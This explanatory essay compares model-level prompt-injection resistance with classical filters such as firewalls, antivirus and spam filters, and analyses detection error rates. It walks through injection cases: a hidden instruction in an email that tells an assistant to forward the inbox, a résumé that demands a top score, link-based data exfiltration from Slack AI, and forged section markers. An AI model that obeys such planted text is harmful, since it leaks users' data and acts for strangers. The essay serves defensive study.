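# Learned prompt-injection resistance compared with firewalls, antivirus and spam filters

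## Filters that screen input and models trained to rank instructions

Prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model reads text from someone without authority over it, such as the sender of an email or the owner of a web page, and follows that text as an instruction. Developers respond partly by training the model to rank instructions by their source, so that a stranger's email does not outrank the owner of the mailbox. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy, and the model's resulting tendency to resist injected instructions is learned resistance.

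Security engineers were filtering hostile input long before models were trained to resist prompt injection. Web application firewalls inspect requests to websites, antivirus engines inspect files, and spam filters inspect mail. None of them guarantees protection, since each stops some attacks, misses others and blocks some harmless input by mistake. Engineers have seen this for decades, so the filters' record is a natural comparison for a trained model, which gives no guarantee either. How much of that record applies to a model depends on how each defence works.

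### How a filter reaches a verdict

A signature is a stored pattern that identifies one known attack or family of attacks. The *signature* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) security glossary gives a binary string in a virus as an example. Y-Security's *M1049 Antivirus/Antimalware*, a copy of an entry in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue of attack techniques and countermeasures, lists file hashes, byte sequences and command-line arguments as patterns that antivirus engines use. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a whole file. When a copy of the Emotet malware arrives, the engine computes its hash, finds a match in its database and quarantines the file.

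A match of this kind is close to proof, but the lack of a match is weak evidence that a file is safe, because changing one byte of a file changes its hash. A byte sequence may still match an altered copy, and NIST's glossary allows for signatures that catch some new variants of known malware. Still, NIST's 2013 *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* described toolkits that let unskilled attackers send a unique file to every victim, and concluded that controls resting largely on signatures could not keep up.

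A heuristic is a rule of thumb that a person writes about traits attacks tend to share, so it can catch an attack that nobody has catalogued. A web application firewall (WAF) inspects web requests and blocks those that match attack rules before they reach the application. The Core Rule Set (CRS) is an open-source collection of heuristics for these firewalls. CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* describes a scheme in which each matching rule adds points to the request's total instead of blocking the request directly: 5 for a critical match, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. After all the request rules have run, the firewall denies the request if the total has reached a threshold, which is 5 by default.

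One critical match is therefore enough to block a request. A request with letters in its Content-Length header, which should hold only digits, scores 5 and is blocked. A request that triggers two notices scores 4 and passes. More than 50 rules deal with SQL injection, an attack on the database behind a website, so a real attempt can easily score 15 or 20. A rare attack may trigger only one rule, and it would then pass if an operator had raised the threshold to 7.

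With a statistical detector, nobody sets the points by hand. The detector scores an input by features learned from labelled examples. In 2002 the programmer Paul Graham, in *A Plan for Spam*, proposed such a filter for email. It needs two collections of mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages, and it counts how often each word turns up in each. In the example that Graham gives, "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and in 3 of 500 legitimate ones, so its spam probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.006), or 0.971. When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 in either direction and combines them:

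P(spam) = p1·p2·…·p15 / [ p1·p2·…·p15 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − p15) ]

Graham's filter treats a message as spam when the result exceeds 0.9. Two words with spam probabilities of 0.9 are enough to give 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.99, so most messages score close to 0 or 1. Graham found that the exact cutoff hardly mattered.

Graham's later spam filter, described in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, calculated its word weights from the mail itself. It gave "free" a spam probability of 98% in a subject line and 65% in the body of a message. By contrast, a person decided that a critical match in the Core Rule Set is worth 5 points. Graham did set some values by trial and error, such as 0.99 for a word that had appeared only in spam.

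### Where the filters stand

A WAF checks each request before it reaches the application. With the Core Rule Set, it also checks each response before it reaches the user, using a separate score with a threshold of 4. By the time it checks the response, the application has already carried out the request, so blocking the response can stop stolen data from leaving but cannot undo an action.

Antivirus software runs in more places. NIST's guide tells organisations to specify it for each type of machine, from mail and web servers to laptops, and suggests a policy that staff scan email attachments before opening them. MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) reports that Graham-style spam filters first appeared close to the reader, in mail programs and in proxies, small programs that sit between the mail program and the server. Brown University's *You've Got (Junk) Email* describes the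 aim as removing unwanted messages before the user sees them.

In all these positions, the filter is a separate program that does not change the target. A firewall does not fix a flaw in the application behind it, and a spam filter that catches a fraudulent email does not make the recipient harder to fool.

InformIT's *Intrusion Detection Overview* defines a false positive as an alarm for legitimate activity and a false negative as a failure to detect malicious activity. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a detector flags. Moving the detection threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The Core Rule Set's documentation warns that raising the threshold above the default lets a substantial number of attacks through. Even so, operators commonly introduce the rules on a live site with a threshold as high as 10,000, which blocks practically nothing, and lower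 it gradually as they clear up the false positives. Graham likewise built small biases into his counts to protect legitimate mail.

### Prompt injection in an email assistant

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, uses the example of an email assistant built on a language model, with functions to read, send and forward messages. The model's input includes a system message from the developer that describes the job and the functions, a user message from the owner of the mailbox, and tool outputs, which are whatever the functions return.

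A user asks an assistant for the latest email. The assistant calls a function to read it, which adds the email's text to the model's input. The email proposes a meeting at ten. Further down, in type too small for the user to notice, it also tells the assistant to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address. A model without resistance does so, and the attacker gets the messages by sending one email, without ever accessing the mailbox directly.

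This is an indirect prompt injection, because the instruction arrives in third-party content, and the victim is usually the user. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the instruction, and the victim is the developer. An example is a customer who tells a car dealer's chatbot to sell a car for one dollar.

Hiding an instruction is easy because the model receives the characters, not their appearance on the screen. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a job applicant who adds an order to a résumé in a very small font, telling a screening model to award the top score. Similar attacks have targeted real products. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration against Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace messaging service. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel. When a colleague later asked the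 assistant about something confidential, it retrieved both the secret and the attacker's post, then followed the post by producing a link that contained the encoded secret and sent it out when clicked. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) mentions an incident in which a coding agent read the title of a GitHub issue, a public bug report, and then ran the attacker's code.

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, where a user tries to make a model break its own safety rules by asking for something harmful. An injected instruction can look innocent. The StruQ paper gives the example of an order to print the number 10, which is harmless until the number is a job applicant's score. Similarly, "Forward my inbox to this address" is a normal request to an email assistant when it comes from the owner of the mailbox and an attack when it comes from anybody else. Whether an instruction is an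 injection therefore depends on who gave it, whereas a malware signature can ignore the sender because a malicious program is malicious whoever sends it.

### Why a model does not separate data from instructions

The StruQ paper groups prompt injection with older flaws in which commands and data share a channel. Early telephone networks used a 2,600-hertz tone on the voice line to signal that a caller had hung up, and a man known as Captain Crunch got free calls by playing that tone into the handset with a toy whistle from a cereal box. SQL injection exploits the same kind of flaw, because the database receives a command and a visitor's input in one string. Engineers fixed both problems by separating the channels. Databases do this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input separately so that the database never reads the input as a command.

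In December 2025 David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He argues that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a fix can enforce that difference within the engine. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so it has no such difference to enforce. Detecting injections, training the model to favour instructions over data, and marking which text is data all try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. He therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection.

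A security boundary, such as the one a parameterised query creates, is a separation guaranteed by design to hold for every input. According to the NCSC, a trained model has no such boundary inside its prompt, and David C prefers to describe it as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, chiefly with ordinary code that limits what the model can do. For instance, an assistant should not have access to powerful tools while it reads mail from strangers.

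He also warns against deny-lists, which block known bad phrases such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, because an attacker can rephrase a request in infinitely many ways. A deny-list works like a set of antivirus signatures, but a sentence is even easier to vary than a file. His warning applies less directly to detectors that learn from examples.

The argument is strong on what a model lacks by construction, but it does not settle how far training can lower the success rate of attacks, which is an empirical question. The StruQ team would presumably accept much of the argument, since they set out to give language models an interface that is safe by design and reported that their system was not yet fully secure.

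### How developers train resistance

Wallace and colleagues proposed the order of priority in April 2024. The system message ranks highest, followed by the user's message and then tool outputs. The model should still follow a lower-ranking instruction that is aligned with the higher ones, as when a customer asks the car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish. It should ignore a misaligned instruction, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

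"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes training examples for both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned ones, it splits a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts, places the parts at different levels, and trains the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For misaligned ones, it uses "context ignorance", which trains the model to give the answer it would have given had it never seen the lower-ranking text. For web pages, a second model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote instructions into search results to confuse the first, which was trained to give its original answer anyway.

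The StruQ paper had appeared two months earlier with a simpler version of the idea. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits Wallace and colleagues with the first training-based response, but StruQ has the better claim. Its recipe is short enough to give in full:

1. Start with an ordinary training set in which each example has an instruction, some data to apply it to, and a good answer.
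2. Leave half of the examples unchanged, so that the model keeps its general ability.
3. For the other half, pick a second example at random and append its instruction to the first example's data. In half of these cases, put a fake answer and fake section markers in front of it, as if the first task were finished and a new one had begun.
4. Keep the first example's good answer as the target. It contains no response to the appended instruction.
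5. Adjust the model's weights until the target answers become likely.

This training does not require malicious text. The instructions appended to the data section are harmless and wrong only because of their position, so the model learns to ignore instructions there regardless of what they ask for.

The data section therefore needs a boundary that an attacker cannot forge. StruQ's front-end, an ordinary program that prepares the model's input, marks the sections with reserved tokens and deletes any copy of them from the data. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one copy can join the text on either side into a new copy. This design guarantees that no reserved tokens remain in the data. How the model treats correctly marked data still depends on training, and an attacker can try imitation markers that the program does not delete.

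SecAlign, from a partly overlapping team later in 2024, changed the fifth step. StruQ rewards the right answer and does nothing explicit about the wrong one. For a classifier with two possible outputs this would be enough, since raising one lowers the other. A language model has vastly more outputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10^45 possible answers of ten tokens, and making one of them likelier has little effect on most of the others, including the one the attacker wants. Chen and Chaudhuri's team therefore gave the model both answers to the same injected input: the answer to the legitimate instruction, to prefer, and the answer to the injected one, to avoid. The training minimises

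loss = −log σ( R(good) − R(bad) ), where R(y) = β · log[ p(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ]

x is the injected input, p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before the training, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the good and the bad answer widens, and the comparison with p₀ keeps the model from changing so much that it loses its skills. In tests on Llama-7B, StruQ lowered the average log-probability of the bad answer to about −140, and SecAlign to as low as −300.

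Two years later the SecPO paper found a weakness in p₀. The frozen copy is vulnerable to injection, so keeping the new model close to its behaviour on injected inputs preserves some of the vulnerability that training should remove. Chen and colleagues instead use the frozen copy's probability for each answer when the injection is absent. In a comparison on a newer Llama model, this lowered the log-probability of the bad answer from about −400 to about −700.

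OpenAI now applies the same principle with an automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that train against each other. The attacker edits one piece of what the defender reads, such as a single search result, and can test drafts before submitting a final version. It earns a reward when it misleads the defender. The defender earns its reward for resisting and for completing the original task, since otherwise an email assistant could succeed by refusing to read any mail. OpenAI used the method to train GPT-5.6, but the team still calls robustness "far from solved".

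### The filter, the detector and the trained model

An injection detector, such as Meta's PromptGuard, is a separate classifier that screens text for prompt injection before or after the main model reads it. People often call both detectors and models trained to rank instructions "prompt injection protection", but the two differ about as much as a spam filter and a sceptical reader.

| | Classical filter | Injection detector | Trained model |
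|---|---|---|---|
| Examines | A web request, a file or a mail | Text on its way into or out of the main model | The whole input, with each part marked by source |
| Produces | Pass or block | Pass or flag | An answer or an action |
| Missed attack | The attack reaches the target | The main model reads the injection and may still ignore it | The model carries out the attacker's instruction |
| Mistaken alarm | Harmless traffic disappears | Harmless text disappears | The model refuses or ignores a legitimate request |

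The mail about the ten o'clock meeting would probably get past every classical filter, because it contains no advertising or program and involves no web request. An injection detector might flag a sentence that addresses an AI system and withhold the mail, in which case the user would not hear about the meeting. A trained model that works as intended reads the whole mail, reports the meeting and forwards nothing. Chen and Chaudhuri's team require SecAlign to answer the legitimate instruction even while under attack, whereas a detector may refuse.

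An injection detector is structurally similar to a spam filter, since it is separate from the model it protects and classifies text. A model trained to rank instructions has no counterpart among firewalls, antivirus and spam filters, because it is itself the target of the attack. Relying on learned resistance to decide whose instructions take effect is called model-enforced privilege. Commercial products often combine detectors with trained models, which makes test results harder to interpret. The SecPO team point out that GPT-5.5 runs with several proprietary defences, so its score does not measure the trained model alone.

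### What the test results count

Researchers measure security against prompt injection by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that achieve their goal. In the SecAlign tests, the attack was an order to print a particular word, placed at the end of the data in 208 test examples, the position most favourable to the attacker. An attack succeeded if the model's response began with that word. StruQ used nearly the same test, and the ASR for an undefended Llama model depended heavily on the attack. Appending the order worked in 6% of cases, while preceding it with a fake answer and the genuine section markers worked in 96%. After StruQ's training and filtering, both figures were 0%.

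By a standard statistical rule of thumb, zero successes in 208 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.4% for the attack tested, and it does not measure resistance to other attacks. A security boundary would have to hold for every input, which no number of failed attempts can establish.

A low ASR also means little without a measure of false alarms, which for a detector is the false positive rate. A model trained to rank instructions does not flag inputs, so Wallace and colleagues tested whether theirs still followed harmless requests. On most test sets it did so almost as often as a model without this training, but it did worse on innocent questions about its system message and on permitted requests that resembled jailbreaks.

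Attackers can also try more than once. ASR@k is the share of tasks that an attacker breaks within k attempts, and the SecPO team report it for k = 800. It matters even more whether the attacker learns from failure. In a static attack, like the printing order above, the attacker fixes the text in advance without regard to the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises it in response to how a particular defence behaves. The StruQ team tried this on their own system with nine variants of the section markers, each close to the real ones but different enough to survive the deletion. How much a published ASR shows about a defence depends on which kind of attack was used. Meta-SecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, had a single-digit ASR against static attacks and one above 95% against the strongest adaptive ones.

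## What spam filters, antivirus and web application firewalls have prevented

A filter's value is hard to measure because nobody observes what would have happened without it. An antivirus program can count the files it quarantined, but some of them would never have run, and the count leaves out every file it missed. Better evidence comes from studies that follow an attack to its outcome or compare computers with and without the filter. Researchers did both for spam and malware, mostly between 2008 and 2014, and the protection they measured varies far more than the near-perfect scores of laboratory tests suggest.

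### Spam filters and the spammer's income

A mail server can refuse a message before reading it if the sending machine is on a blocklist, a shared record of machines that have sent spam before. If the server accepts the message, a content filter such as Graham's scores the text, and the mail goes to the inbox or the junk folder. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, monitored one blocklist, the Composite Blocking List. It held four to six million addresses at a time, all of them machines that had sent mail to spam traps, which are mailboxes that exist only to attract spam.

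Content filters and blocklists each make up for a weakness in the other. The team studied Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that built every message from a template with random variations, so a stored pattern of one message would miss the next. Varying the text doesn't change the reputation of the computer that sends it. A spammer can also switch to a newly hijacked computer with a clean record, but its messages still have to advertise the same goods, using words and links that a content filter may recognize. The blocklist seems to have missed few computers that mattered, since more than 75% of the Storm machines that never appeared on it never reported delivering any spam.

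The researchers infiltrated the Storm botnet to find out what happened to the mail. Storm's operators sent their orders through intermediate machines, and the team ran eight of these in March and April 2008. It changed the links in the spam templates that passed through them, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. Storm would have sent the same mail anyway. The team also added its own test accounts to the address lists to see where the spam landed.

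About 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy advertisements reached the test inboxes at Gmail, fewer than 2 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department, set slightly more permissively than the default, let through 131 in every 100,000. Hotmail refused most of the spam at the server, while Gmail accepted much of it and later moved it to the junk folder. The team warns against ranking the services on one campaign over a few weeks, but its figures are more useful than the block rates that mail providers announce for themselves, because a provider cannot count the spam it failed to recognise.

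Protection varied much more outside the big services. The researchers compared how often delivery to 10,879 mail domains succeeded before and after the sending computer appeared on the blocklist. The success rate fell at most domains, either because of the blocklist or because their filters had learned to recognise the content. However, many small domains appeared to have no effective defence.

The team mainly wanted to know how much money the spam made. The table covers two of the spam campaigns, one that advertised an online pharmacy and one that posed as an electronic postcard to get people to install Storm.

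| | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Messages that a mail server accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The 28 purchases averaged just under $100 and would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. Whether that is a profit depends on the cost of sending:

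profit per message = d · c · m − s

where d is the share of messages that reach a reader, c the share of readers who buy, m the spammer's income from one sale and s the cost of sending one message. In this campaign d · c was 28 in 347.6 million, or about 0.08 sales per million messages. The researchers assumed that the spammer keeps half of each sale, which makes m about $49. Spammers for hire charged a little under $80 per million messages, so a customer of theirs would need about 1.6 sales per million to break even. Kanich and colleagues concluded that paying somebody to send this spam would make sense only at a price 20 times lower.

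The number of messages does not appear in the formula, so a spammer who loses money on each message cannot recover it by sending more. A filter that halves d halves the income per message while s stays the same. Filters therefore hurt a business that depends on volume even when some spam still gets through.

Storm nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers suspected that its operators were selling the drugs themselves, because the pharmacy mail and the mail that spread Storm went to an almost identical mix of domains. An operator who owns the botnet pays mainly for its upkeep, which the team guessed would cost as much as two or three good programmers. That cost doesn't depend on how many messages the botnet sends, so sending more does make up for a lower d. The team estimated that it had seen about 1.5% of Storm and that the whole pharmacy campaign took in about $7,000 a day.

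According to the team, blocklists drove spammers to use botnets, and content filters drove them to vary their messages and send more of them, but the problem itself had not changed much. If the guess about Storm's ownership is right, filters had at least reduced profit margins so far that only a group with its own botnet could profit from a campaign like this one.

These conclusions rest on 28 sales, and the researchers caution strongly against applying their conversion rates to other campaigns. They also had no inbox figures for most mail services, so they couldn't tell how many people ignored the spam and how many never saw it. There is some indirect evidence that filters mattered. Storm sent far more mail to the United States than to any other country, yet the response rate there was the lowest, and the researchers attributed most of the differences between countries to filtering quality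 and user education.

The formula also describes an attacker who sends the same prompt injection to a million mailboxes. An injection detector lowers d, and learned resistance lowers c, because the injection now has to work on the model. But m may differ. An attacker who earned $5,000 from each hijacked assistant would break even at 0.016 successes per million messages, a fifth of the pharmacy campaign's rate. The postcard campaign, which aimed to infect computers rather than sell pills, infected one for every 265,000 addresses, while the pharmacy campaign made one sale for every 12.4 million. The team estimated that such campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 computers to Storm every day. Filtering that makes selling pills barely profitable may therefore do little to stop an attacker who wants the contents of a mailbox.

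### Antivirus in everyday use

*A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of antivirus software modelled on a medical trial. In the winter of 2011–12, the researchers sold 50 people identical laptops with Trend Micro's antivirus installed and asked them to use the machines normally. Participants brought the laptops in every month and earned back the price if they attended every session. At each session, the researchers ran diagnostic tools that list things like new browser add-ons and programs that start automatically, and examined any suspicious file that the antivirus had let through.

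In a four-month study of 50 laptops, the antivirus detected 95 threats on 19 of them, not counting repeat detections of the same file. The researchers found another 20 suspicious files that it had missed. They first judged two of these harmless, leaving 18 missed threats on ten laptops. The full report, *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018), counts all 20 as threats: 12 unwanted programs, 7 pieces of adware and a fake antivirus program that demanded payment details. By that count, the product caught 95 of 115 threats, or 83%. If the 12 unwanted programs do not count as malware, the figure is 92%. Two testing laboratories gave the same vendor's product 98% and 99% for the same period.

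A detection rate of 83% means that 17 of every 100 threats get through, compared with one at 99%. The true rate in use may be lower still, because the calculation leaves out any threat that escaped both the antivirus and the diagnostic tools, and the researchers accepted the product's own 95 detections as correct. However, most of the missed threats were nuisances that changed a home page or showed advertisements. The sample was small, one laptop accounted for 28 of the detections, and the researchers recruited on a university campus. Trend Micro helped fund the work, which is a reason for caution, although a sponsor probably didn't want a result below the laboratories' scores.

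Disagreement between the vendor and the researchers about what counts as a threat is a likelier explanation for the misses than slow updates. Months after the trial, the researchers scanned the 19 missed files that they had managed to capture, and the same product still flagged none of them. Injection detectors will face the same difficulty. For example, one person would call a web page that asks AI assistants to recommend a product an attack, and another would call it an advertisement.

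Users can also easily overlook a threat that antivirus misses. When the researchers asked users about such a threat, eight had noticed something strange about the computer and seven had not.

Every participant had the antivirus, so the researchers could not measure how many laptops would have been infected without it. They inferred that 38% would have been, assuming that each blocked file would otherwise have infected its laptop. Volume 14 of Microsoft's *Security Intelligence Report* compares protected and unprotected computers in the second half of 2012. Microsoft's removal tool runs every month on most Windows computers that update automatically and deletes selected common malware. If the administrator agrees, it also reports whether the computer has antivirus software that is running and up to date.

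About 24% of the computers Microsoft studied had no antivirus protection. Each month, Microsoft's malware removal tool cleaned 11.6 to 13.6 per 1,000 unprotected computers, compared with 1.4 to 3.8 per 1,000 protected ones. Unprotected computers were on average 5.5 times as likely to be found infected, and Microsoft told its customers that antivirus software could reduce infections by more than 80%.

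That advice assumes that the correlation is causal, and it comes from a company that supplies antivirus software. Several things push the ratio up. Some malware switches the antivirus off, so the infection causes the lack of protection. Some people switch it off themselves. On Windows 8, which came with antivirus built in, the ratio was 16.2, and Microsoft suspected that some unprotected users wanted to run tools for pirating software, which antivirus blocks. The removal tool also looks only for widespread malware, the kind that antivirus vendors know best.

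The ratio also depended on which malware was circulating. Unprotected computers were 14 times as likely to be infected in Georgia but only 1.6 times as likely in South Korea, because a fake security program and a program that downloads other malware were infecting protected and unprotected machines there in similar proportions. The 2018 trial report cites a 2009 comparison by SurfRight, the vendor of a supplementary scanner, which found malware on 32% of protected computers and 46% of unprotected ones. People who run an extra scanner often already suspect an infection, so SurfRight's gap may be too small, while Microsoft's is probably too large.

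Computers with expired antivirus offer a somewhat fairer comparison. Microsoft's *New infection rate data for unprotected computers* reports that more than half of unprotected Windows 8 users were unprotected because their antivirus had expired. Many had presumably let a subscription lapse, so they should resemble protected users more closely than people who turned the software off on purpose. SC Magazine's *Microsoft report explores dangers of running expired security software* gives rates from a later Microsoft report for Windows 8 and 8.1 computers outside company networks. Malware had infected 0.6% of those with current protection, 2.2% with expired protection and 2.4% with none.

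An expired product was thus almost worthless, even if it still held every signature it had received. Some products may stop scanning altogether when the licence ends, which would explain part of this. The rest suggests that antivirus depends on a supply of new signatures and that old ones quickly become less useful. Learned resistance cannot lapse with a subscription, and a user cannot switch it off to run something forbidden. But it learns nothing new until the developer trains the model again. An injection detector can have both problems, because an application's developer has to install it and keep it current.

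### Web application firewalls

Counting what a firewall prevents is harder than counting what antivirus prevents. A firewall's log lists blocked requests, but their number can be much larger than the number of prevented break-ins. Automated scanners send the same attack to thousands of websites without checking whether each site runs the vulnerable software, and the attack fails on sites that don't run it, with or without a firewall. The log's list of blocks also omits attacks that the firewall did not recognize. The researchers in the antivirus trial could search a laptop for malware that had got through, but finding missed attacks on a website would require searching the application's own records and its database.

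A convincing study would put the same vulnerable application online with and without a firewall and count the successful attacks on each, or compare break-ins at many similar sites. Reasoning from a firewall's design is weaker evidence, but it supports a modest conclusion about the Core Rule Set. The rules describe common forms of known attacks, so they should stop a scanner that sends those forms unchanged, which matters most when the application has an unpatched flaw. An attacker targeting one site can download the same open-source rules and rewrite a request until it passes, and may not need to if the flaw is in the application's own logic.

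A web application firewall's settings matter as much as its rules. If an operator never finishes clearing up false positives, and so never lowers the high starting threshold or turns off log-only mode, the firewall blocks almost nothing. For antivirus, Microsoft's finding that 24% of computers were unprotected measures this kind of gap between owning a defence and having it work. The equivalent figure for firewalls would be the share of sites that run them in log-only mode or with the troublesome rules switched off. Without it, a block rate under default rules is weak evidence of how well websites are protected in practice.

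Operators of injection detectors face the same problem, and they too can raise a threshold or ignore an alarm when too many harmless emails disappear. A trained model is less comparable because its developer settles the trade-off between resistance and obedience during training. If the model too often treats a company's own documents as suspicious, the company has no threshold to adjust, but it can reword its prompts or choose another model.

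### Mass attacks and chosen victims

Antivirus vendors know least about zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before it becomes public. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013) explains how Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș, two researchers at the antivirus company Symantec, worked out how long such attacks last. They took flaws whose disclosure dates they knew and looked up the malware that Symantec had linked to each. They then listed every file in the company's records that the signatures for that malware had detected, and searched for the first time any of those files had appeared on a customer's computer. If a file had appeared before the disclosure, somebody had been using the flaw in secret.

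They found 18 such flaws. The records came from 11 million computers whose owners had agreed to share data, according to eWeek. The Register (2012) reports that the attacks dated from 2008 to 2011 and that 11 of the 18 had previously gone undetected. The attacks began between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure, and 312 days before on average. After disclosure, the number of attacks on a flaw grew by up to 100,000 times.

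So a flaw tends to have two periods of use. For most of a year a few attackers exploit it, presumably against chosen targets, because the flaw loses its value once somebody notices it. After disclosure, other attackers join in. Signatures arrive in time for most of the second period, when most victims are attacked, but too late for the people the first attackers chose. A heuristic might catch some of the early attacks by their behaviour, but evidently it did not catch enough of them to reveal the flaws.

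Spam filters likewise have more evidence against bulk senders than against targeted attackers. Storm needed hundreds of millions of messages to make 28 sales, and each message left traces on the blocklist and in the filters' training mail. A fraudster who sends a single plausible email to one company's accountant leaves almost none, because the mail account has no bad record, the email contains no words typical of spam, and nobody else has received it. *Spamalytics* did not measure this kind of fraud, so its figures for Gmail and Hotmail don't show how those services would treat such an email.

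If an attacker plants a prompt injection on thousands of web pages, someone who collects injections will eventually find it. A detector can then learn to recognize it, much as an antivirus vendor adds a signature. An injection hidden in a single email to one executive's assistant is more like an exploit that defenders haven't discovered yet. Learned resistance has a better chance than a signature of stopping this kind of attack, because it doesn't depend on anyone having seen the wording before. How much better depends on how well attackers adapt to the model, and adaptive attacks have already done well against Meta-SecAlign.

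There is the least evidence about these selective attacks. Bilge and Dumitraș could date an attack only if Symantec had eventually written a signature for it. An exploit that was used on a few people and never discovered is missing from the 18, so the true average may be well above 312 days.

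## What an error rate means for mass attacks and for a persistent attacker

Laboratory tests of a filter usually measure its true positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks it catches, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs it flags. The probability that a given alarm is real depends on both rates and on how common attacks are, and hidden instructions to AI systems are far rarer than spam.

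### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector screens a large pile of documents. Attacks that set off an alarm make up a fraction P(attack)·TPR of the pile, and harmless documents that do so make up P(harmless)·FPR. The share of alarms that are real is the first fraction divided by the sum of the two:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack)·TPR / [ P(attack)·TPR + P(harmless)·FPR ]

Judging a test by its accuracy alone ignores P(attack), a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the formula to software that searches a computer system's logs for signs of a break-in. In its example, a small site writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every trace, its FPR would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds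 of the alarms to be real. Lowering the TPR to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, so false alarms matter much more than missed attacks here. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop caring. He mentions that burglars are advised to beat an alarm system in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms.

If half of all mail is spam, a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 0.1% catches 4,950 of the 5,000 spam messages in every 10,000 messages and flags about 5 harmless ones, so about 99.9% of its alarms are real. The antivirus vendor Kaspersky (2026) put spam at 44.99% of global mail traffic in 2025, which gives the same result. If the same detector looks for injections and one document in 100,000 carries one, ten million documents contain 100 injections. The detector catches 99 of them but also flags about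 10,000 harmless documents, so only about 1% of its alarms are real.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, then separated real injections from harmless mentions, partly by hand. It confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about 0.8 per 100,000, which is close to the figure assumed above. At that rate, 0.8% of the detector's alarms would be real.

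The researchers call their count a lower bound, because a search for known English phrases misses disguised or unfamiliar wording. But many of the injections they found are not attacks in the usual sense. Some site owners tell AI crawlers not to reuse their text, and others plant an instruction to detect automated visitors. In the full collection, which also draws on two other search services, only 13 of 15,387 injections were attempts to extract secrets, and they were on 10 pages. Even if all 10 pages had come from the crawl, fewer than one alarm in 100,000 would concern an attempt to steal data.

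An assistant doesn't read random pages, though, and attackers can influence which ones it reads. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found two campaigns that had pushed their pages up the search rankings so that AI agents would find them. The crawl also leaves out mailboxes and most social media. Google scanned the same archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Growth of that size would raise the share of the detector's alarms that are real only from 0.8% to about 1%.

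The phrase search works like a set of signatures. It matched 20,350 pages in the crawl, of which 48% contained an injection. The other 10,674 were harmless, which is an FPR of roughly 1 in 110,000, about what Axelsson required. Google's own scan produced the same kind of false alarm on research papers, blog posts and security articles that quote injections to explain them. The TPR of the phrase search is unknown because nobody has counted the injections it missed.

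Learned detectors do much worse on harmless text that resembles an attack. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested a detector that scored almost perfectly on data like its training set but flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security topics. They chose those prompts to provoke mistakes, so the false alarm rate on ordinary mail should be lower. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector that examines the record of an agent's actions raised 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the records came from hijacked agents. At 0.1%, only 1 alert in 250 was true.

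Even the best published tests can hardly confirm an FPR as low as the web figure requires. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports how many injections each detector catches at an FPR of 1%, because harmless tool outputs vastly outnumber injected ones. An FPR of 1% is stricter than usual, but at 0.8 injections per 100,000 documents, fewer than 1 in 1,000 alarms would be real. The paper's largest harmless set has 7,504 texts. A detector that flagged none of them could still have an FPR of 0.04%, by the same rule of thumb that applied to the 208 SecAlign examples. To show an FPR below 1 in 100,000, it would have to process about 300,000 harmless texts without an alarm.

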